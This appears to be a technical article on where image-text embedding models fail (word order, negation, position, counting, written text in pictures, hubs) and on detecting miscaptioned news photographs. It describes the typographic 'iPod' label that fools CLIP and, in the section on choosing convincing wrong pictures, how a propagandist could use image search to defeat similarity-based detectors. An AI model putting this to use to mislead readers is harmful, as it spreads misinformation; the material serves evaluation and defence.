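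Contrastive training does little to teach a model word order, because the wrong captions in a training batch almost never contain the same words as the right one in a different order. If only one caption mentions a mug, a lid, red and blue, a model can identify it from an unordered "bag of words", and its loss falls almost to zero. If the batch also contained a caption with the colours swapped, such a model would give both captions the same similarity to the image. The right caption's probability could not exceed 0.5, so the loss could not fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. To reduce it further, the model would have to learn which part has which colour.

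Standard search tests have the same weakness. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions of two common test collections, most models lost little accuracy.

Many of ARO's wrong captions are absurd or ungrammatical, so a model can often reject them without the picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two text-only models on ARO and similar benchmarks, one that scored captions for plausibility and one that scored them for grammar. On 9 of 10 tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models. For their own benchmark, also called SugarCrepe, they had ChatGPT write plausible wrong captions, checked them by hand, and balanced the examples so that neither text-only model had an advantage.

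Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMCLIP*, ran newer models on SugarCrepe. The table shows how often each chose the right caption.

| Model | Swapped attributes | Swapped objects | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM2Vec, first version, 2 billion parameters | 49.5% | 42.0% | 64.6% |
| VLM2Vec, second version, 2 billion | 62.5% | 53.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 2 billion | 75.1% | 70.2% | 83.0% |
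| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion | 84.5% | 69.4% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion, choosing between the captions | 95.7% | 89.8% | 94.5% |

Newer embedding models are much better, but even the best one in the table gets about one in six attribute swaps wrong. The last row shows the language model from which Alibaba built the smaller Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Kim, Wu and colleagues conclude that training a model to produce embeddings makes it worse at distinguishing who does what to whom. They may be right, but the comparison favours the language model, which processes both captions together, while the embedding model scores each one separately.

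Shortening the embeddings makes this error more common. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, varied the length of one model's embeddings from 512 to 1,536 numbers. As length increased, accuracy on swapped attributes rose from 58.9% to 62.3%, while accuracy on replaced attributes, such as "green" for "red", rose only from 77.3% to 77.7%. A shop that shortens its embeddings should therefore include swapped attributes in its tests.

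### Position and number

Left and right are even harder to distinguish. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) gave ten encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, a photograph and its mirror image, with a caption that fitted only one of them. They repeated each test with the opposite caption to correct for any preference for unmirrored photographs. With this correction, all ten encoders scored between 47% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%.

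The correction matters because a model can score the original photograph higher even when the caption is wrong. In the equivalent test for vertical positions, one CLIP model gave the original photograph the higher score 68.9% of the time with the right caption and 66.0% of the time with the wrong one.

Rewording the query is unlikely to help. For photographs of two objects on a clean background, a simple classifier could tell left from right using part of the embedding, with 77% to 99% accuracy. But when Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for a pair that could recover this information, they found one for only one of the ten encoders. In cluttered scenes, even the classifier did no better than guessing.

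One cause is that people seldom write such details down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that the meaning of "left" depends on the point of view, so people describing pictures prefer "next to". They also give exact numbers for small groups but write "several" or "a group of" for larger ones, and models likewise count small numbers better than large ones.

Comparing the results for queries such as "set of four glasses" and "set of six glasses" tests counting. CLIP was barely better than guessing at counting. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that recent multimodal language models often match specialised counting systems when prompted to locate each object first, though they are overconfident about their counts. An embedding model cannot locate objects in response to a particular query, because it encodes the photograph before the customer searches. A shop should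 take pack sizes from its product data.

### Negation

Someone who searches for "shoes without laces" may get mostly shoes with laces. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench to measure this problem. In one of its tests, a model chooses among four descriptions of a picture, such as "This image includes A but not B". Most CLIP-type models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. On one collection, CLIP was right on 82% of questions where the correct answer named something in the picture and on 3% where it named something absent. Larger models did no better.

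A tester can recognise this error by comparing a model's accuracy on the same objects with and without negation. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* found that CLIP's two accuracies added up to roughly 100%. If a model recognises laces correctly 90% of the time and gets "without laces" right 10% of the time, it is ignoring the word "without".

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Know-Thy-Not* why the error persists. Suppose the first number in an embedding measures how much a picture shows a shoe, and the second measures how much it shows laces. A laced shoe is then (1, 1) and a slip-on is (1, 0).

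| How the model treats "shoes without laces" | Query | Dot product with the laced shoe | Dot product with the slip-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "without" | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Ignores the laces | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Counts laces against the picture | (1, -1) | 0 | 1 |

Kim, Choi and colleagues argue that contrastive training can at best produce the second row. The pictures that match the query have no laces, so pulling the query towards them does not make the second number negative. Their proof covers only this pull, in a simplified model. Training also pushes mismatched pairs apart, which could make the number negative if the batch contained similar shoes with laces. The researchers expect this push to teach the model a general reaction to words like "no" rather than which object to avoid. So although a single vector can express the third row, a model is unlikely to learn it from ordinary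 captions.

Their remedy needs no training. It removes the unwanted object from the query embedding, then lowers the score of any picture that resembles that object. They tested it on collections in which every picture contains the wanted object and some also contain the unwanted one. CLIP alone had a ranking score of 63.2, where 100 means that all the correct pictures come first. Removing the unwanted object from the query raised the score to 73.2, and adding the check on the picture raised it to 82.8. However, the method depends on software that can identify which object the customer wants to avoid.

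Ordinary search tests are a poor measure of how well a model handles negation, because it can find the picture for "white canvas shoes on a beach, with no laces" from the canvas and the beach alone. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of standard retrieval scores. In Alhamoud and colleagues' test, adding a negation to the captions lowered CLIP's recall@5 only from 54.8% to 48.0%.

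This also affects how to judge their remedy, fine-tuning on millions of captions with negations. Recall@5 on the negated captions rose to 57.8%, but it also rose to 54.5% after fine-tuning on the original captions, so the negations added only 3.3 of the 9.8 points gained. The multiple-choice test gives clearer evidence of a benefit. Accuracy was 34.7% after fine-tuning on ordinary captions, 47.3% with negated ones, and 54.4% when the training also included multiple-choice questions.

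Embedding models from 2026 still mishandle negation. Song and colleagues measured 53.2% accuracy on NegBench's multiple-choice questions for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Embedding and only 38.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Writing inside the picture

Many web pictures contain text that their captions repeat, so contrastive training rewards a model for recognizing text. The text can then override what the rest of the picture shows. In the best-known example, which OpenAI published in 2021, CLIP classified a photograph of an apple as a Granny Smith with 85.6% probability. With a paper label reading "iPod" stuck to the apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% probability.

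Printed text can mislead product search even when nobody intends to deceive. A T-shirt with "coffee" printed on it may appear in a search for coffee, and a "free gift" banner may make unrelated products look alike to the model. But text in an image is often useful. The name on a medicine box, for example, is the best clue to what is inside. Newer models also train on scanned pages and slides, where the text usually contains the answer, so there is little reason to assume the problem has gone away.

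A search team can test whether writing in an image affects its ranking by making two copies of each of 100 product photographs that contain no writing. The team adds the name of a different product to one copy and a meaningless word of the same size to the other. It then searches for the added product name and counts how often each copy appears in the first ten results. The copies with the meaningless word show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the picture.

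### Pictures and texts in one list

Many models place pictures and texts in separate regions of the shared space. In 2022, researchers at Stanford found that the centres of CLIP's picture and text embeddings were 0.82 apart, in a space where every embedding has length 1. The two encoders produce embeddings in different regions before training starts, and training does little to bring them together, because the InfoNCE loss does not penalise a gap that lowers every picture-text similarity equally.

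The gap does no harm when all the items are photographs, but it distorts the ranking when a collection mixes photographs with text-only items, because a typed query is closer to almost any text than to any picture. For example, a customer's search for "red mug" might have an average similarity of 0.50 to texts and 0.20 to photographs.

| Item | Similarity | Similarity minus the average for its type |
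|---|---|---|
| Text of a kettle manual | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Photograph of a red mug | 0.31 | 0.11 |

Subtracting the averages puts the mug first. A shop can also rank each type separately and merge the two lists. It can test for the gap by taking products that have both a good photograph and a good description, storing the two as separate items, and counting how many of the first ten results are texts. If nearly all are, the type of item is affecting the ranking more than its content.

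Models that process pictures and text with the same network may have a smaller gap. *UniME-V2* (2025) describes one such model and reports a significant reduction, but a shop should still run the test before mixing the two types.

### Hubs

A hub is an item that turns up in the results for many unrelated queries. In a space with many dimensions, some embeddings lie close to the average of the collection, so they are fairly similar to almost everything. A photograph of a crowded kitchen shelf might appear in searches for mugs, kettles and spices without being the best result for any of them.

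A team can find hubs by running a large and varied set of queries and counting how often each product appears in the first ten results. With 10,000 queries and 50,000 products, each product appears twice on average. A product that appears 400 times may be a hub, or it may be a good match for a common need, so someone has to read the queries that returned it.

The same count also shows which products never appear. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes items that cannot be the nearest match to any query, which can happen when a system ranks by dot product. For example, an embedding of (2, 2) lies halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4), so its dot product with any query is the average of theirs and can never exceed both. Cosine similarity avoids this because every item is the best match for a query that points in its own direction, though customers may never type such a query.

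One remedy is to subtract each product's average similarity to a sample of past queries from its similarity to the current query. Suppose the kitchen shelf has a similarity of 0.30 to "red mug" and an average of 0.27, while a red mug has a similarity of 0.28 and an average of 0.18. The corrected scores are 0.03 and 0.10, so the mug comes first. The sample must be varied, because a sample full of searches for mugs would penalise every mug.

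### The limits of a single vector

Some failures would remain even with perfect training. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a search engine that must be able to return any possible set of *k* items as its first *k* results. Every item in the set has to score at least 2γ above every item outside it, where γ is a chosen margin. If each embedding has length 1 and contains *d* numbers, then

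number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*

Each set needs its own query embedding. For any two different sets, the two queries must rank some two items in opposite orders, each by a clear margin, so the query embeddings must be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of embeddings can all be that far apart, and the limit depends on *d*. For example, 100 products form 4,950 pairs. With γ = 0.1, embeddings of three numbers allow at most 11³ = 1,331 sets and embeddings of four allow at most 14,641, so covering every pair takes at least four numbers.

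The table gives the minimum for larger collections with the same margin.

| Items in the collection | Any 10 items | Any 100 items | Any 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |

Some of these minimums exceed the 2,048 numbers in a typical large model's vectors, but they assume a gap of 0.2 in similarity. In CLIP, the medians for truthful and mismatched news pairs were only 0.08 apart. With a gap of 0.02, the minimum of 3,296 falls to about 1,700. Also, no shop needs to be able to return every possible set of 1,000 products. However, the formula gives only a lower bound. For pairs from 100 items, that bound is four numbers, but Weller and colleagues needed about 18 when they adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the right answers.

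They also built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short texts about what people like. The queries are simple ("Who likes apples?"), and each has two correct answers. Embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct answers in their first 100 results. In a version with only 46 texts, the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct answers in its first two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that was given all the texts and queries together, answered every query correctly.

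The models' failure on LIMIT suggests that their training did not prepare them for arbitrary combinations of items. It does not show that they have reached the mathematical limit, because vectors of twelve numbers are enough to represent the small version perfectly, and the models used 1,024 or more.

Storing several vectors per item helps. Weller and colleagues found that a model with one vector per word or part of a word did much better on LIMIT, though far from perfectly. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that, for a specially constructed family of tasks, the length of a single vector has to grow exponentially with the size of the task. Keyword search almost solved LIMIT, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when synonyms replaced the original words, compared with 39% for one embedding model. A shop that expects queries such as "mugs or bowls, but not travel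 mugs" can run a separate search for each part and combine the results.

### People and AI-generated pictures

Image search can exaggerate stereotypes. In 2015, before CLIP existed, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, reported that women made up 11% of the people in Google's image results for "CEO" but 27% of chief executives in the United States. In 2021, a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found gender imbalances in CLIP's results for queries that did not mention gender. The team reduced the imbalance by removing the parts of the embedding most closely associated with gender.

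To test for this, a shop can collect neutral queries, such as "runner" or "office worker", and have people record who appears in the first 20 results. The right comparison is with all the relevant pictures in the collection, because a search engine cannot show pictures that the shop doesn't have. If half the relevant pictures show women, chance alone can move the share showing women in the first 20 results for a single query by about 22 percentage points either way, so the test needs dozens of queries.

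Search models may also favour AI-generated pictures. In 2023, a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that image-text models tended to rank generated pictures above real photographs that were at least as relevant to the query. Adding generated pictures to the training data strengthened this bias. The team tested models available at the time, so the result may not hold for newer encoders.

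A shop can test its encoder by generating a picture to match each of 100 product photographs and having people discard the pairs that are not equally relevant. If the encoder scores the generated picture higher in much more than half of the remaining pairs, sellers who use such pictures have an unearned advantage.

### How well the remedies work

Adding swapped captions as hard negatives, the obvious way to teach word order, brings modest gains. Kim, Wu and colleagues trained the same small CLIP model on 3 million pairs in several ways. It scored 59.7% on SugarCrepe with ordinary training, 62.4% with hard-negative captions and 65.7% with hard-negative captions and pictures. Training it to imitate the internal states of a multimodal language model raised the score to as much as 72.1%. On Winoground, all these versions scored between 4% and 8%.

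Hard negatives can even make a strong embedding model worse. Song and colleagues generated pictures with graded errors and used them to further train the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Embedding. With ordinary contrastive training, the model's average score over three benchmarks fell from 60.4% to 55.3%. Training it instead to reproduce a reranker's scores for the same pictures raised the average to 64.1%. As in distillation from a larger model, the reranker's scores indicate how wrong each picture is.

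A reranker can also reorder the results directly. The one from Li and colleagues at Alibaba bases each candidate's score on the probability it assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the candidate meets the request. The table shows Song and colleagues' results for 8-billion-parameter models. The first column gives results on SugarCrepe++, a test in which a model has to score two differently worded correct captions above a wrong one.

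| Model | Swapped words | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 55.7% | 38.9% |
| The same, after learning from a reranker | 63.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Reranker | 81.6% | 26.1% |
| The same, after training on graded errors | 83.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, the original language model | 72.6% | 73.9% |

Reranking is the most effective fix for swapped words, but an ordinary reranker is almost useless for negation. The language model it was trained from handled negation well, so the reranker probably lost the ability in training. Ordinary relevance data may teach a model that any shoe is a good answer to a query about shoes. Training on graded errors restored most of the ability.

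These tests include the right answer among the reranker's candidates, but a real search may not. If the vector search returns the right mug in its first 100 results for 80% of queries, even a perfect reranker of those results can put it first for only 80%.

Confusion between left and right takes less computation to fix. Before an encoder produces its embedding, it computes features for each small patch of the picture. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use these features to calculate a second vector that records where things are, and store it beside the embedding. On an index of 118,287 pictures, accuracy at telling left from right rose from 51–53% to 81–96%, depending on the encoder. The extra step took less than a millisecond per query and did not affect queries that mention no position.

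Benchmark gains are less trustworthy when a model can answer without using the image. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that its training method improved CLIP's score by 21.9% on ARO's word-order tests but by only 8.3% on SugarCrepe, which is harder to solve by grammar alone. Even SugarCrepe may have shortcuts, since *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) found that simple rules, such as comparing caption lengths, did about as well as CLIP on many benchmarks of this kind. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) acknowledges that its own questions about parts and wholes have this flaw, because a model can guess how a man and his pants are related without the image.

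### A small audit

A shop can avoid this flaw by testing with matched pairs from its own catalogue. Each query fits one picture but not the other, so a model can't improve its score by preferring one text or one picture.

| Error | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | red mug with a blue lid | blue mug with a red lid |
| Position | shirt with a pocket on the left | shirt with a pocket on the right |
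| Negation | shoes with laces | shoes without laces |
| Number | set of four glasses | set of six glasses |

1. For each type of error, choose 100 pairs of products whose photographs are otherwise as similar as possible. Take each pair from a different product line, because ten pairs of nearly identical mugs tell you little more than one.
2. Write the queries the way customers would type them. Ask two people who have not seen the model's scores to confirm that each query fits only one of the pictures.
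3. Compute the similarity of each query to both pictures. The pair passes only if each query scores higher with its own picture.
4. Count the pairs that fail.

A model that picks at random fails 75% of the pairs, while one that ignores the difference between the queries fails every pair because it picks the same picture both times.

The margin of uncertainty depends on the number of pairs, *n*, and the share that fail, *p*:

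95% margin = 1.96 × square root of (*p* × (1 - *p*) / *n*)

If 18 of 100 pairs fail, the margin is 7.5 percentage points, so the true failure rate is probably between about 10% and 26%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. If none of the 100 pairs fail, the formula doesn't work, and the test shows only that the true failure rate is probably below 3%.

Comparing two models means testing both on the same pairs and looking only at those where one passes and the other fails. For example, the new model might pass 14 pairs that the old one failed, and fail 4 that the old one passed. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the new model is probably better.

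The shop should then repeat the queries on its live search, where filters, keyword matching and a reranker may correct some of the errors. It can use its search logs to see how much the remaining errors matter. If 2% of searches contain a negation and half of those fail, fixing negation would improve 1% of searches.

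## Flagging pictures with the wrong caption

Genuine pictures with misleading text were the most common kind of visual misinformation that 49 fact-checking organisations checked in 2026, ahead of altered pictures and AI-generated ones, according to a count cited by Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*. In one example, a photograph of a 2020 rally in Amish Ohio appeared with the claim that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024.

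### What similarity can catch

A post can mislead with a genuine picture of something else, an altered or generated picture, or false text beside a picture that matches it. The table has two rows for genuine pictures because the similarity between picture and text depends on how close the real subject is to the claimed one.

| What is wrong | Example | Does similarity catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine picture, different subject | Flood photograph captioned as a wildfire | Usually |
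| Genuine picture, similar subject | Flood photograph captioned with another city | Rarely |
| Altered or generated picture | Water added to a photograph of a dry station, captioned as a flood | Rarely |
| False text, fitting picture | Portrait of a mayor, captioned with an invented resignation | Rarely |

An altered picture can score well on how closely it matches its caption, because the forger makes it fit the text. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Bilingual Multimodal Misinformation Detection and Localization*, built 104,000 test cases from news photographs partly in this way. A language model wrote a false version of a caption, a second model found the part of the photograph that the new caption was about, and an image editor changed that part to match. A detector that looks for disagreement between picture and text has little to find there.

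Detecting AI-generated pictures is a separate task, and it doesn't settle whether a post misleads. In *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*, Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) collected 9,576 posts with AI-generated pictures and trained models to classify them as jokes, art or misinformation. The best model was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Models that used both the picture and the text did better than those that used only one.

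Checking the mayor's portrait doesn't help because it does show the mayor, so someone has to check the claim instead.

### How embeddings choose a convincing wrong picture

Researchers need many examples of mismatched posts to train a detector, and real ones are slow to collect. *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) therefore created them automatically from the photographs and captions of four news outlets. Swapping pictures at random would have made them too easy to detect, because CLIP could find a caption's true picture among four random ones 97% of the time.

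They instead searched for a plausible wrong picture in four ways:

- the picture with the highest CLIP similarity to the caption
- the picture whose own caption was most similar to the caption
- a picture of the same person at a different event
- a picture of the same type of place, such as a destroyed road

The two stories had to be at least 30 days apart and, except in the same-person searches, could not share names. CLIP chose a photograph of flooding in New York for a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami. Luo and colleagues then discarded weak matches until the CLIP model they used scored the wrong picture higher than the true one in half the cases.

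Luo and colleagues showed 200 picture-caption pairs to paid workers, who were not allowed to use a search engine. The workers recognised 96% of the genuine pairs but only 35% of the false ones.

A propagandist can also use the tool that finds mismatches to choose a convincing picture for a false story, by typing the story into an image search and taking the best match from an archive of real photographs. Because the search ranks pictures by their similarity to the text, the chosen picture will have a high similarity score, so a detector that relies on similarity is weakest against this method.

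The method also takes little compute, finding matches for 400,000 captions in one to two hours on eight graphics processors. Luo and colleagues acknowledged that others could misuse it, but argued in 2021 that a targeted attack would still need a person or a model to write the captions. Language models now write such captions easily, so that argument is less reassuring than it was.

### A similarity threshold

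The simplest detector flags every post whose picture-text similarity falls below a cut-off. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a small network on this similarity score alone. The network correctly classified 80.7% of NewsCLIPpings pairs and 70.9% of the truthful and out-of-context pairs in VERITE, which come from real posts.

The first figure is surprising for a dataset designed to defeat CLIP. Luo and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP to select the pictures than Papadopoulos and colleagues used in their test. That probably explains the difference. If so, a defender gains an advantage by using a different encoder from the attacker's, at least until the attacker switches too.

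An example from *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) helps illustrate the methods. It pairs a real aerial photograph of flooding in Mabi, a district of Kurashiki in Japan, with the invented caption "This photo shows the 2025 flood in City A." A government mapping agency took the photograph on July 9, 2018.

Suppose the first number in an embedding measures flooding, the second measures houses seen from above, and the third depends on the place and date given in a text. Nothing in the photograph shows the place or date, so its embedding is (4, 3, 0).

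| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Flood in Mabi, 2018 (true) | (4, 3, 1) | 0.98 |
| Flood in City A, 2025 (false) | (4, 3, -1) | 0.98 |
| Wildfire in Mabi, 2018 (false) | (0, 3, 1) | 0.57 |

The false city and year change only the caption's third number, which doesn't affect the dot product because the photograph's third number is zero. A famous landmark or a legible street sign would help, but most flood photographs have neither.

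Real scores show nearly the same thing. In VERITE, the median scores for truthful and miscaptioned pairs were only 0.02 apart. A cut-off of 0.23 would let a typical miscaptioned post through, and raising it to the median for truthful pairs would flag half of the truthful posts.

### A classifier on both embeddings

A classifier can use both full embeddings instead of only their similarity. It might learn, for example, that a caption about a march is suspicious if the picture shows only two people. It takes little more compute to run than a similarity threshold, but it has to be trained on labelled examples.

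Luo and colleagues trained CLIP this way on their own dataset. It correctly classified 70% of the genuine pairs but only 50% of the false ones. Training on a much larger set of matches raised its overall accuracy from 60% to 66%.

Such a classifier can also learn to tell true captions from false ones without using the pictures. *NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) collected 545 pictures from Nepal, mostly from fact-checkers' articles, each with one true and one false caption. A classifier on top of CLIP caught 58% of the false captions. A text-only model scored about 95% on a measure that averages its performance on true and false captions. It had learned how the captions were written. Punctuation and length alone separated most of the true captions from the false ones, and removing the punctuation cut the model's score by about 21 points. Anyone training a classifier should therefore also train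 one on the text alone, because if it does nearly as well, the pictures are contributing little.

A classifier is no more likely than a threshold to judge the Mabi photograph correctly, because both use embeddings that contain no information about where or when it was taken. The classifier could memorise well-known pictures, but that would not help with photographs of a new flood.

### Comparing two captions for one picture

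If the same photograph appears elsewhere with another caption, a system can compare the two texts. Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021), in *COSMOS*, do this in three steps:

1. Software finds up to ten objects in the picture and draws a box around each.
2. For each caption, an image-text model picks the object that matches it best.
3. The system flags the picture if both captions describe the same object but have different meanings.

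In the last step, the two boxes count as the same object if their shared area is more than half of the total area they cover. For example, if each box has an area of 100 and they share 80, the shared fraction is 80 / 120 = 0.67. The captions count as different if their text similarity is below 0.5.

The boxes matter because two captions can differ without either being wrong, as when one describes the speaker on a stage and the other describes the crowd. On 1,700 pictures with two captions each, COSMOS was right 85% of the time, while a model that compared only the captions was right 77% of the time.

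COSMOS would probably miss the Mabi post, even if someone had already found the true caption. Before comparing captions, it replaces names with general words, so "Mabi" and "City A" both become "location". This helps the model learn what objects look like, but here it removes the evidence that the captions name different places. Both captions then describe a flood in a location, so the system treats them as the same story.

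When COSMOS flags a picture, it doesn't determine which caption is false. Aneja and colleagues leave that question to later research. A reasonable first guess is that the older caption is true, but a careless newspaper may have published it.

### Searching for the original

A reverse image search takes a picture as the query and returns web pages that contain it. *Graphical Models of False Information and Fact Checking Ecosystems* describes how human fact-checkers run these searches on services such as Google Images and TinEye, then compare the scene with Google Street View to find where the picture was taken.

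Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021), in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking*, automated the search in both directions. Their program searches with the picture and collects page titles and the captions beside the picture from up to 20 results. It also searches with the caption to find up to ten other pictures. A neural network then compares the caption with the collected texts and the picture with the collected pictures, giving more weight to items that seem relevant.

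This is the first method with a good chance of catching the Mabi post. If the search finds the agency's record, that record shows the photograph existed in 2018, so the photograph cannot be of a flood in 2025. A system should extract and compare the dates and places in the caption and the record. Measuring how similar the two texts are would bring back the original problem, since both are about floods.

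The search results can also mislead. A page about a flood in City A proves nothing about this photograph, and ten websites that copied the false caption are still one source. Ni therefore trains a model to judge both whether the post is false and whether the evidence is sufficient to decide. The model groups copied reports and abstains if the origin of the photograph is missing. In a test with incomplete, irrelevant and misleading evidence, Ni's method and an ordinary confidence score each left the least certain fifth of cases undecided. On the rest, the error rate was 8.5% with Ni's method and 13.8% with the confidence score. Sufficiency is partly a matter of opinion, though, and two human reviewers agreed on it in only 82% of the cases they both checked.

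The table compares published results on NewsCLIPpings, where guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Uses web evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on CLIP embeddings | No | 66.0% |
| Similarity alone, larger CLIP | No | 80.7% |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Yes | 84.7% |
| SNIFFER, a multimodal language model | Yes | 88.4% |
| Six similarities and a small network | Yes | 90.0% |

The last row is the six-score classifier of Papadopoulos and colleagues. It is much simpler than the two systems above it, and a version of it did well with only 710 training examples. They take this as a sign that systems can score well on the test by using shortcuts. The genuine pairs came from large news sites, so a search often returns the article a pair came from. A true post from an eyewitness has no such article, so a system that has learned to rely on finding one may flag the post.

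### Language models that gather evidence

In *SNIFFER*, Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) adapted a multimodal language model that could describe pictures but, before training, recognised only 4.6% of the mismatched pairs of pictures and captions. They first trained it on news photographs and their captions, to teach it to use names instead of words such as "man". They then trained it on 35,536 genuine pairs and the same number of mismatched pairs with explanations, which GPT-4 wrote by comparing each picture's original caption with the false one.

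SNIFFER checks the caption in two ways. It looks for a contradiction between the picture and the caption, using a Google service that names people and things in the picture. It also compares the caption with text from pages where the picture has appeared. The language model then combines the results into a verdict and an explanation.

The first check would find a flood in both the Mabi photograph and its caption, so it probably wouldn't flag the pair. The second could catch the mismatch if the search returned a page naming Mabi. But fewer than 60% of the test pairs had any such text. Adding the second check raised overall accuracy only from 88.2% to 88.4%, perhaps because Google's service had already used the web to identify what was in the picture.

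Qi and colleagues also tested the explanations on ten people, using 20 mismatched posts. When people had first taken a post for genuine, they changed their minds 87% of the time. The test included no genuine posts, so it can't show whether a mistaken explanation would persuade people just as easily to reject one.

Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues (2025), in *MERIT*, get similar work from an ordinary language model, GPT-4o-mini, without training it. The model goes through four stages:

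1. It looks for signs that the picture is altered or generated.
2. It rates whether the picture shows the subject of the headline fully, partly or not at all, and gives a confidence score.
3. It writes nine questions about the headline in three rounds, searches the web for each and summarises the answers with their sources.
4. It applies fixed rules to reach a verdict. A post passes only if the headline is true, the picture is genuine and the two fit together.

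MERIT searches for the headline but not for the picture. If City A had a flood in 2025, the search would confirm the headline. The photograph would count as a partial match, because it shows a flood but not which one. The rules accept a partial match if the model's confidence is at least 0.7, so the post could pass. If City A had no flood that year, MERIT might catch the post, but only because the text was false.

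Other systems do search for the picture. *DEFAME* (2024) describes a model that can choose among a reverse image search, a web search, a search for related pictures and a tool that estimates the country where a photograph was taken. *Multimodal Climate Disinformation Detection* (2026) gives GPT-4o the results of a reverse image search and a search for the claim. For a post like the Mabi one, a buyer should insist on the reverse image search.

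### MERIT's scores and errors

Shopnil and colleagues tested MERIT on 1,000 posts from MMFakeBench, a mixed collection in which 70% of the posts are misinformation. MERIT was right 75.1% of the time. It caught 79.1% of the misinformation and wrongly flagged 34.3% of the genuine posts. On 5,000 further posts, its accuracy was again 75.1%.

The MERIT paper emphasises the system's F1 score of 81.65%, compared with 74.0% for an earlier system that used the larger GPT-4V. The two scores seem to be calculated differently. MERIT's covers only the misinformation class, while the earlier system's is probably an average over both classes. If the earlier score also covered only misinformation, that system's published precision and recall would imply an accuracy of about 64%, but its reported accuracy was 76.8%. Averaged over both classes, MERIT's F1 is about 71.5%, slightly worse than the earlier system's.

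F1 for one class is also easy to inflate when most posts are false. A stripped-down version of MERIT scored 82.7%, higher than the full system, by flagging nearly everything, including 97% of the genuine posts.

MERIT made 249 errors. The 103 false alarms had two main causes:

- **A picture that only partly matched the headline.** This accounted for 61% of the false alarms. News sites often use stock photographs or general illustrations. MERIT flagged a true report about a beached whale because the photograph showed a whale but not the location.
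- **A true event with little coverage.** MERIT flagged a genuine report about Northwestern University's victory in the Gator Bowl, an American football game, because the search found little about it.

The other 146 errors were misses. Shopnil and colleagues do not sort them by cause, but their detection rates imply that 91 were genuine pictures with the wrong caption, 47 were false texts and 8 were altered or generated pictures. Genuine pictures with the wrong caption were the hardest kind of misinformation to catch, with a detection rate of 70%.

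Without web search, MERIT raised fewer false alarms (23.7%, down from 34.3%), but it also caught fewer of the false texts (69%, down from 84%).

Checking 1,000 posts cost about $16 in model fees. Each post also needed up to nine searches, so checking a million posts could take up to nine million searches.

### When most posts are truthful

Test collections contain a much higher proportion of misinformation than a platform does, which makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts are mismatched, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 8,000 mismatched posts and 49,500 correctly captioned ones.

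| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched posts | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Other posts | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 flags (14%) are correct. The false alarm rate is low, but posts with the right caption outnumber those with the wrong one by 99 to 1, so most flags are false alarms.

Automatic removal would delete about six legitimate posts for every misleading one. For 90% of removals to be right at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of legitimate posts. MERIT wrongly flags 34.3% of legitimate posts when it detects 70% of misleading ones. At those rates it would flag about 347,000 of the million posts, and 2% of the flags would be right.

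The same detector is much more useful for choosing which posts people review. A reviewer who checks posts at random finds one mismatch in every 100, while one who checks only flagged posts finds one in about seven. Aneja and colleagues' annotators needed about 45 seconds to compare two captions for a picture. At that speed, reviewing the flagged posts would take about 720 hours, compared with 12,500 hours for all the posts. Real reviews would take longer, because the reviewer must first find the original picture. Reviewers who skipped that step would probably make many mistakes, since Luo and colleagues' workers were often fooled without a search engine.

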